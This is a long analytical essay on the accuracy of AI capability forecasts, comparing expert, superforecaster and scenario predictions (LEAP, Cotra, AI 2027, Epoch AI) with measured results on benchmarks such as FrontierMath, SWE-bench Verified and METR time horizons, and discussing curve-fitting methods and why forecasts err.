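LEAP, the expert panel that forecast FrontierMath scores up to 2030, also predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

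The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2026 forecast was certainly too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later systems do worse on newer problems. The 2030 forecast can no longer be too high, with five years to go. However, the top quarter of superforecasters on the panel predicted at least 60% by 2030.

But the score rests on very few problems. A reader of the institute's post points out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, the standard error is

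√((1/3 × 2/3) / 15) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points. A 95% interval for the share of such problems that GPT-5.2 can solve runs from about 15% to 58% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, and from 12% to 62% by a more conservative exact method. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get at least 5 out of 15 about 5% of the time.

The baseline was no more certain. According to the same reader, each of the four leading models had solved just one problem, though together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is four more than any one of those models but only two more than all of them combined. The question asked for the best single score, so only the first comparison matters for the forecast.

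On 15 problems, the experts' forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 amount to about two and five problems solved. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points. Luck can also raise the result, because the question resolves at the highest score any system achieves, and several equally good systems get several chances at a lucky run. The experts' forecasts were too low under the question's rule, but how far they underestimated what the systems could do is much less certain.

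### Forecasts of the time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of software task they can complete. It has people do each task and records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps: a model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes. With t as the time a person needs, the curve has the form

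logit(probability of success) = a − b ln t

The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by e^(−1.39/b), because the logit of 80% is 1.39. If b is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Forecasts of the two measures can't be compared without this conversion.

Time horizons have no upper limit and have grown exponentially, so errors are easier to interpret in doublings, log₂(y/m), than in hours. If the forecast m is 2 hours and the outcome y is 8 hours, the forecast is two doublings too low.

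In April and May 2026, LEAP's participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

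That reading is already above the public's median. A further gain of 10% would pass the experts' median, and a gain of 13% would pass the superforecasters'. The experts had expected about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, but more than one doubling came within the first 18 days. All three medians therefore look likely to be too low, unless the measure changes or no later system does noticeably better.

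Participants also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two medians imply about 1.2 doublings in the rest of 2026 and then about 1.2 more over the next three or four years. The experts expected a similar slowdown on FrontierMath.

The measure is not very stable. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although neither model had changed. METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding, and when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. An 80%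 horizon on this mix of tasks may not mean what LEAP's participants had in mind.

Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that start from 1.5 hours, as LEAP's did, are above the 2 to 30 minute range, so doublings are a more reasonable unit for them.

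### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions. Her forecasts for 2025 were mostly somewhat too high. In January 2026, she published new ones on Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster.

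Cotra abandoned the forecast less than two months later, after METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, at least two doublings above her old median.

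An estimate of 12 hours does not by itself prove her forecast too low, because it is only half of her original median. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably.

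Choices in the analysis matter about as much. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, which would put it near 7 hours. Correcting errors in the human completion times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Even so, Cotra's forecast had implied 2.3 doublings for the whole year, and METR's central estimate implied that 1.3 of them had happened by February. Her conclusion that 24 hours was too low seems reasonable, but it was a new forecast rather than a measured result.

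Her forecasts of practical achievements were closer. She had listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably produce a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video.

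AI had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI systems had proved new results, but people doubted that the systems could explain them well enough to write the paper. No AI had organised a wedding or matched a top player at a complex new game. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra's stated probabilities imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August, it had completed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, with more than four months left. Her forecasts were probably a little too cautious overall, mostly in mathematics. She adds that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI too.

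### AI 2027 and the case that forecasts were too high

The best-documented overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. It concluded in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

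For each prediction, the authors estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Grouping the predictions by category gave an overall pace of 58% to 66% of the scenario's, depending on the method. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, but grouping by category accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

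The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and its authors count Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the actual result. The forecast was 10.5 points too high, and only about a fifth of the predicted gain occurred. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated this benchmark, so the two errors are not fully independent evidence.

The verdict on time horizons depends on which prediction the authors grade. METR's 80% time horizon had advanced 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. But the graph originally published in April 2025 contained an error that made the curve too steep. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph, so the forecast readers saw at the time was too high.

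OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth that much in June.

"Uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research, got the worst grade. One of the authors commented on Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, that this part of the grade was 17%, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. They did so because a METR trial had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project accepted that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The low grade reflects a real error about the level of uplift, but it isn't good evidence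 that uplift grew slowly during 2025.

When the authors graded the scenario again later in 2026, they estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from their first estimate but still slower than the scenario. Some of the increase may come from dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark score that had been so far off.

A scenario also differs somewhat from a median forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the 2027 timeline a modal prediction, meaning the single most likely one, and says the authors were never confident of it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario can therefore be treated as roughly the median forecast, at that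 time, of one forecaster with very high expectations, but not as the view of the whole team.

The central trajectory that was on pace in 2025 rises to an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by December 2026. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so reaching 120 hours would take 5.3 doublings in less than eight months, or one about every six weeks. Unless progress becomes far faster than anything METR has recorded, the trajectory will turn out much too high. LEAP's median forecast for the same measure and deadline, 3.4 hours, looks too low.

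In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against forecasts of how useful AI would be for research, but it does not show that forecasts of benchmark scores were too high. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and a system can keep improving on those tasks while lagging on real work.

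### Which score counts

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high, but by how much depends on how attempts are counted. The scenario's own team counted single attempts, which put Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5% in August 2025, more than 10 points below the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, credits the same model with 80%, 5 points below the forecast, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September. The review therefore calls the forecast remarkably close. Its higher scores probably come from runs in which the model made several attempts in parallel and submitted the best.

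The choice of rule can even reverse the direction of a forecast's error. Suppose the organisation behind a benchmark tests one system twice on the same day. The system scores 60% with standard test software, which is the same for every developer's models, and 95% with software adapted to that system. A forecast between those scores would be too high if the rule counts the first result and too low if it counts the second.

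A forecast of 80% would be 20 points too high against the lower score (60%) and 15 points too low against the higher one (95%), or errors of −1.0 and +1.6 in logits. Whether any median forecast between those scores is too high or too low would depend on which score is used.

The forecasting question would have to name the test software as well as the source of resolution, because both scores would come from the same organisation.

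## Extrapolating benchmark scores from trends

Forecasters can also fit a curve to past scores and extend it to predict the next score. In the 2022 tournament, simple rules like this did as well as individual participants across the full set of questions. The curve's assumptions are easy to inspect, but its forecast can depend heavily on two or three early scores.

### From past scores to a forecast

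The forecaster first chooses a measure, such as the best score on a benchmark, and something to plot it against. The simplest choice is the date, because developers announce when they release a model. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including hardware, data and training methods, so the forecaster assumes that together these will keep improving at the same rate as before.

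Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to a cause of progress, but companies now rarely disclose it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records on 62 systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026. A third option is to extrapolate a general capability index over time and convert the result into a benchmark score, as Cotra did for FrontierMath.

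Next comes the curve. A straight line is easy to fit but eventually passes 100%. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

S(x) = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here S is the score and x is the date, compute or index value. The floor f is the score from guessing, about 25% on MMLU and almost zero on FrontierMath. The ceiling c is the highest possible score, k sets the steepness, and x₀ is the point halfway between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, the formula reduces to

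logit(S) = k(x − x₀)

so the forecaster can convert the scores to logits, fit a straight line and convert the result back.

Forecasters usually fit a curve by choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the scores. If the scores are all low, they have to assume a ceiling, because the early part of the curve looks much the same whether it will level off at 60% or at 100%, and so the data contain almost no information about which is right.

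The last step is to state the forecast's uncertainty. One way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which refits the curve thousands of times to random resamples of the data and reports the spread of the forecasts. This spread reflects random noise in the data, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that the trend will change.

### Tier 4, extrapolated from the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, a forecaster had three record scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath: 6.25% in July, 12.5% in October and 18.75% in December. These correspond to 3, 6 and 9 of the 48 private problems. With t as the number of months since July 2025, least squares gives

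straight line: S = 5.9% + 2.47% × t

logistic curve: logit(S) = −2.70 + 0.249 × t

The line and the logistic curve both pass within one percentage point (less than half a problem) of all three scores, so the data aren't enough to choose between them. But for September 2026 (t = 14), the line predicts 40% and the logistic curve predicts 69%.

The best score that September was GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, so the line was 57 points too low and the logistic curve 29. However, Astra's score comes from the corrected version of the benchmark, which raised the scores of strong systems by 28 to 38 points, enough to account for the logistic curve's whole error. On the original problems, the curve was 3 points too low for May 2026, predicting 45% when Google's co-mathematician reached 48%. The line predicted 31%.

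The logistic forecast looks less impressive after small changes to the data:

| Scores used | Line, September 2026 | Logistic curve, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The three records | 40% | 69% |
| o4-mini solves one problem fewer in July | 45% | 84% |
| o4-mini solves one problem more in July | 36% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro also solves the three problems lost to connection errors | 56% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro's score dated one month earlier | 46% | 81% |
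| GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% replaces Gemini 3 Pro's score in December | 71% | 92% |
| Ceiling of 62% instead of 100% | | 52% |

The first and last scores matter most because the forecast extends a five-month trend by another nine months. Adding 0.1 logits to the December score raises the September forecast by 0.24 logits. If o4-mini had solved one more or one fewer problem in a single run, the forecast could have been as low as 54% or as high as 84%.

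The way scores are dated can change a forecast substantially. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, but Epoch AI had trouble with timeouts and didn't publish the model's score, from a manual run on the ChatGPT website, until January. A forecaster who plots scores by release date would include that score once it appeared and predict 92%, while one who used only the scores available on 31 December would predict 69%. The model's setting matters too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before*, the same model family scored only 17% at the "xhigh" setting, which would not have been a record.

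The 62% ceiling in the last row is roughly the share of original Tier 4 problems that the revision left unchanged, which nobody knew in 2025. With that ceiling, the curve predicts 52% on the original problems, or 83% of those a system could solve. The 83% figure is much closer to Astra's result on the corrected set, though the comparison is rough because some faulty problems may have had usable answers.

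A rough 80% interval for the logistic forecast runs from 23% to 94%, treating each score as an independent random sample of 48 problems. All three systems were tested on the same problems, so the true sampling error may be smaller. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the curve, the ceiling or the benchmark, and the actual score was still above 94%. Three data points are too few for a useful forecast nine months ahead.

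Even so, the curve's forecast of 82% for December 2026 is higher than the betting market's. The median forecast of Manifold's traders in February was about 64%, even though they already knew GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

### Tests on scores held back from the fit

A better way to judge a method is to hide the later scores, fit the curve to the earlier ones and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way on 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

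Two of the methods went straight from release date or compute to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score with a logistic curve. One such measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The typical errors (root mean square) for the best models of their time, in percentage points, were:

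| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting PC-1 from the date, and then the benchmark score from PC-1, worked best, but there were few record-setting models to test on, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some of the test windows were also only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that such short tests provide little evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

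The paper's forecasts for January 2026 provide a longer test. These forecasts use the route through Elo because most leading models had an Elo rating. The table compares the forecasts, made in February 2025, with the medians from the AI Digest survey, which closed a month earlier. The SWE-bench Verified and Cybench forecasts assume the best publicly known software around the model.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Outcome, end of 2025 |
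|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the curve's errors were nearly the same as the crowd's, but slightly smaller both times. On RE-Bench, the curve was far too low. It had to be based on results that METR had obtained without much effort to get the best out of each model, while the outcome was based on the best scores anyone had reported. The curve reached a score of 1, the level of the human experts, around December 2026, a year too late. The 95% interval for that date contained the event, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that it was hardly informative.

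The software setup used to run a model could also change a forecast by more than a year's progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public setup. Curves fitted to the simple setup's scores predicted 54% for January 2026, which is below that 62.2%.

Earlier work relied more on compute. In 2024, David Owen plotted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, against training compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on single ones. This result is now of little use for forecasting leading systems, because companies have stopped publishing their compute figures. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, also improve by computing for longer when they answer, and training compute does not include this.

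Researchers still use Owen's type of curve within a single training run, where they know the compute exactly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a logistic curve fitted to a model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, over its first 80,000 training steps. The curve fitted those scores well, but its prediction for step 1.4 million was 11 percentage points too high. On Winogrande, a similar test, a logistic extrapolation over the same distance was off by only 2 points. A good fit to past scores doesn't guarantee a good forecast, even when the developer, model and training method stay the same.

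The choice of curve may hardly matter when extrapolating over shorter distances. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports predictions of an AI agent's score after 12 hours on a task, based on its scores after 2 and 4 hours and on other tasks of the same kind. Predictions from two different curves had median relative errors of 10.7% and 10.9%.

### One scale for many benchmarks

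A single benchmark gives useful data only while systems score somewhere between its floor and its ceiling, which may last a year or less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one longer series. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all three sets of values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other, so the method can compare two models that were never scored on the same one.

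The formula contains no dates, but the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test the method, Ho and colleagues left out all data after the start of September 2024 and extended the earlier trend. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose this cutoff as a hard test, because the first reasoning models appeared that autumn and then set every new record.

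A trend line whose slope could change once fit best with the change in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. That was some months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning may not fully explain the speedup. The evidence for a sharp break is also weak, because the same procedure found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

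Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its trend predicted 2026 well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Cotra had assumed 15.5 in her January forecasts. Surprises on single benchmarks partly cancel out in an index, which may be why the index is easier to predict than any one benchmark.

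Converting the index back into a benchmark score reintroduces some of the difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have scored well on them yet. If so, forecasts made through the index will tend to be too low for the hardest tests, which in 2025 included FrontierMath Tier 4.

Predicting an index accurately can also be of little help in judging how well models do practical work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on tasks from its staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

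### Epoch AI's projection and a hidden ceiling

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends to 2030. It argues that compute drives progress and can keep growing at its recent pace until then, and that scores usually rise predictably once AI has made some progress on a benchmark. On this basis, the report expected that AI could solve benchmarks such as FrontierMath "as early as 2027". Progress is less predictable on benchmarks where AI still scores near zero, because nobody can tell how much more compute they need.

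In October 2025, Epoch AI added that its projection reached 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. This seemed high compared with the best single run, which had solved 29%, but more believable given that, by Epoch AI's count, 165 of 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once.

The count included 32 runs of GPT-5, which show how quickly extra attempts stop helping:

| Number of GPT-5 runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
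|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the previous doubling. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably never exceed 50%, however many times it was run. As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved and ran it 100 more times on each, and it solved none of them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the sample that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. With generous allowances for further runs of every model, Epoch AI estimated that all of them together would solve less than 70% of the problems.

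The ever-solved share was a good guide to the next few months. On the original problems, the best single score rose to 51.7% by April 2026, approaching 57% but not passing it. On Tier 4, the share was less of a limit. Models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, including 4 that no earlier model had solved. It seems best to treat the share as a rough forecast of the next record, since a new model can also solve problems that all earlier models failed.

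The projection of 70% is harder to judge because it was too high for the original problems but too low for the corrected ones, where Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in June. On the corrected problems, "as early as 2027" also looks slightly too late, since Astra nearly completed Tier 4 in September 2026. Still, the projection was much closer than the LEAP panel's median expert forecast of 55% by the end of 2027.

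Undetected errors in the benchmark were part of the difficulty. When Epoch AI made its estimate in October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10%. It therefore concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but beyond current models. The revision later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. Some of the problems that looked too hard probably had wrong answers in the answer key, which repeated attempts could not have revealed.

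When the highest achievable score on a benchmark is unknown, a forecast from a fitted curve can be too high or too low. If the forecaster assumes the limit is 100% and it is actually 60%, the forecast will eventually be too high. But scores flatten as they approach the limit, and a forecaster who mistakes this for a slowdown in AI progress will predict scores that are too low on a corrected or harder test.

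### When a new training method changes the slope

Forecasters usually extend time horizons as exponentials, so their forecasts depend mainly on the doubling time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, based on models released since 2019, and noted that it might have shortened to about four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 89 days for models released since 2024.

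At these rates, a five-hour horizon would grow in one year to about 16 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 40 hours with four months, and 86 hours with 89 days. By spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. The seven-month trend was clearly too slow, but the measurement can't show which of the faster trends was right.

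Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the faster pace, but the same explanation can support a forecast of slower progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat the time horizon as the product of two technologies, basic language models and reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves spaced out in time grows rapidly while new curves keep arriving and levels off after the last one. On this view, the exponential trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs, and extending it assumes there will be another.

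Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026 and then separate, so the data available in February could not show which was better. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, had already passed in June 2025, whereas METR had found one far in the future. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so the newest and longest ones dominated the fit, while METR fitted the logarithms.

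The single S-curve already looks wrong. Its inflection point was in June 2025, and a logistic curve that starts near zero is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the horizon could only double from its June 2025 level. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about two and a half times the record of three months earlier. That estimate was very uncertain, but Mythos then did at least as well. The two-part model is harder to rule out because it put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and there are too few reliable measurements after that date. Ge and colleagues offered both models as plausible alternatives to exponential growth, without claiming that either was a rigorous forecast.

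### When the measure itself changes

METR's new doubling time came with a new set of tasks, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks. Costa, in a single-author preprint, compared the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions, using the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the new tasks made every horizon longer by the same percentage, the slope b would be 1 and the doubling time would not change. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so ten doublings on the old version would appear as about twelve on the new one. Dividing a doubling time by b gives its equivalent on the new tasks. Without any change in the models, seven months becomes 5.8, and four months becomes 3.3, or about 100 days. That would account for more than half of the difference between four months and METR's 89 days.

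The comparison covers only seven systems, and the interval barely excludes 1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, so no single system produced the result. But Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would detect a true slope of 1.206 only 63% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. His method also ignores the measurement error in the old horizons. The slope is good evidence that forecasters shouldn't join the two series without adjustment, but it is too uncertain to use as a precise conversion rate.

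The choice of scale can create a similar problem. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 in logits, which suggests that the new test shifts all the scores by a similar amount on that scale. The slope was 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms. A forecaster who carries a trend from one test to the other would predict different rates of progress depending on the scale.

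Comparing several trends is one way to guard against such errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that confidence should rise when independent trends agree and fall when they diverge. But there may be fewer independent trends than it seems. In Costa's sample, 52 of the 71 main quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon measurements, which share the same tasks and fitting method, so an error in either could affect all 52.

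## Why forecasts miss, in both directions

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, presents the record as more than ten years of experts underestimating AI progress. It cites Steinhardt's two forecasts for 2023 as an example, but the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so that forecast was slightly too high. Crowds also overestimated scores on FrontierMath in early 2025 and on SWE-bench Verified over the same year, so a tendency to underestimate progress can't explain the whole record.

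### Old baselines and old trends

Surveys usually print the current best score next to the question, and people may adjust too little from that number, which psychologists call anchoring. The number may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI, some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from 55%, the score of an Amazon coding agent, probably because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

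Another question in the survey, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, shows roughly how much an old baseline can lower a forecast. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and their median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. Applying the same growth to the correct baseline would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. Measured in ratios, the old baseline explains about half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they were extending a rate of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

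Something similar may have happened on FrontierMath. LEAP's experts answered in the summer of 2025, but the 19% baseline they saw dated from 16 April. One participant told Murphy and colleagues that the best score had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months. At that pace, the score would reach 40% by the end of the year if the rise is counted from April, which is almost exactly the outcome, but only 33% if it is counted from mid-July, which is close to the experts' median of 31%. The participant's pace was slightly too fast, and nobody knows how many experts overlooked the baseline's date, but overlooking it would be enough to produce most of their error.

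Anchoring fits the other results less well. The AI Digest median forecasts for RE-Bench and OSWorld were about twice the baseline scores, and the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

Forecasters who do look at trends can choose one that is too slow. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, which she soon abandoned as too low, started from the doubling time since 2019. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she also explains why even the recent trend might be too slow. People can split a month-long software project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. An AI system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

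However, it is easy to pick the right trend in hindsight, and trends do not always help. Epoch AI suspects that respondents underestimated Cybench scores partly because they discussed the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating past scores. But the curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted to past scores predicted 66%, which was four points above the respondents' median and 16 points below the outcome, so using it would have corrected only a fifth of the error.

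### Hard for people, hard for AI

Forecasters often judge how hard a test will be for AI by how hard it would be for a person. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes this danger in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers, and the reverse. When he forecast whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, he tried not to give too much weight to how hard they seemed to him. He put the chance at 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median.

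LEAP's low forecasts for FrontierMath were often based on this kind of judgement. One participant noted that many older benchmarks were designed to be just within reach of the AI of the time, while FrontierMath was meant to test the limits of human ability. Another wrote that the problems required deep intuition, and that models would improve slowly until they could train on richer human proofs.

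Human difficulty is still a useful guide. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that AI systems had solved a larger share of the problems in FrontierMath's lower, easier tiers, and METR's time horizon depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. But human difficulty can't explain why the forecast for OSWorld was too low, since OSWorld's tasks are simple for people.

The low OSWorld forecasts may have a related cause. Respondents who gave them thought the tasks required understanding images of a screen, which language models were bad at. But Epoch AI points out that a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The respondents seem to have imagined an AI system doing the tasks the way a person would. Some FrontierMath problems have similar shortcuts.

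### A new training method

OpenAI's o1 and o3 were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who extended the scores of earlier models would have missed the effect of this training. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate would have been 8 points too low after a year, which is more than the gap between o1-mini and o1.

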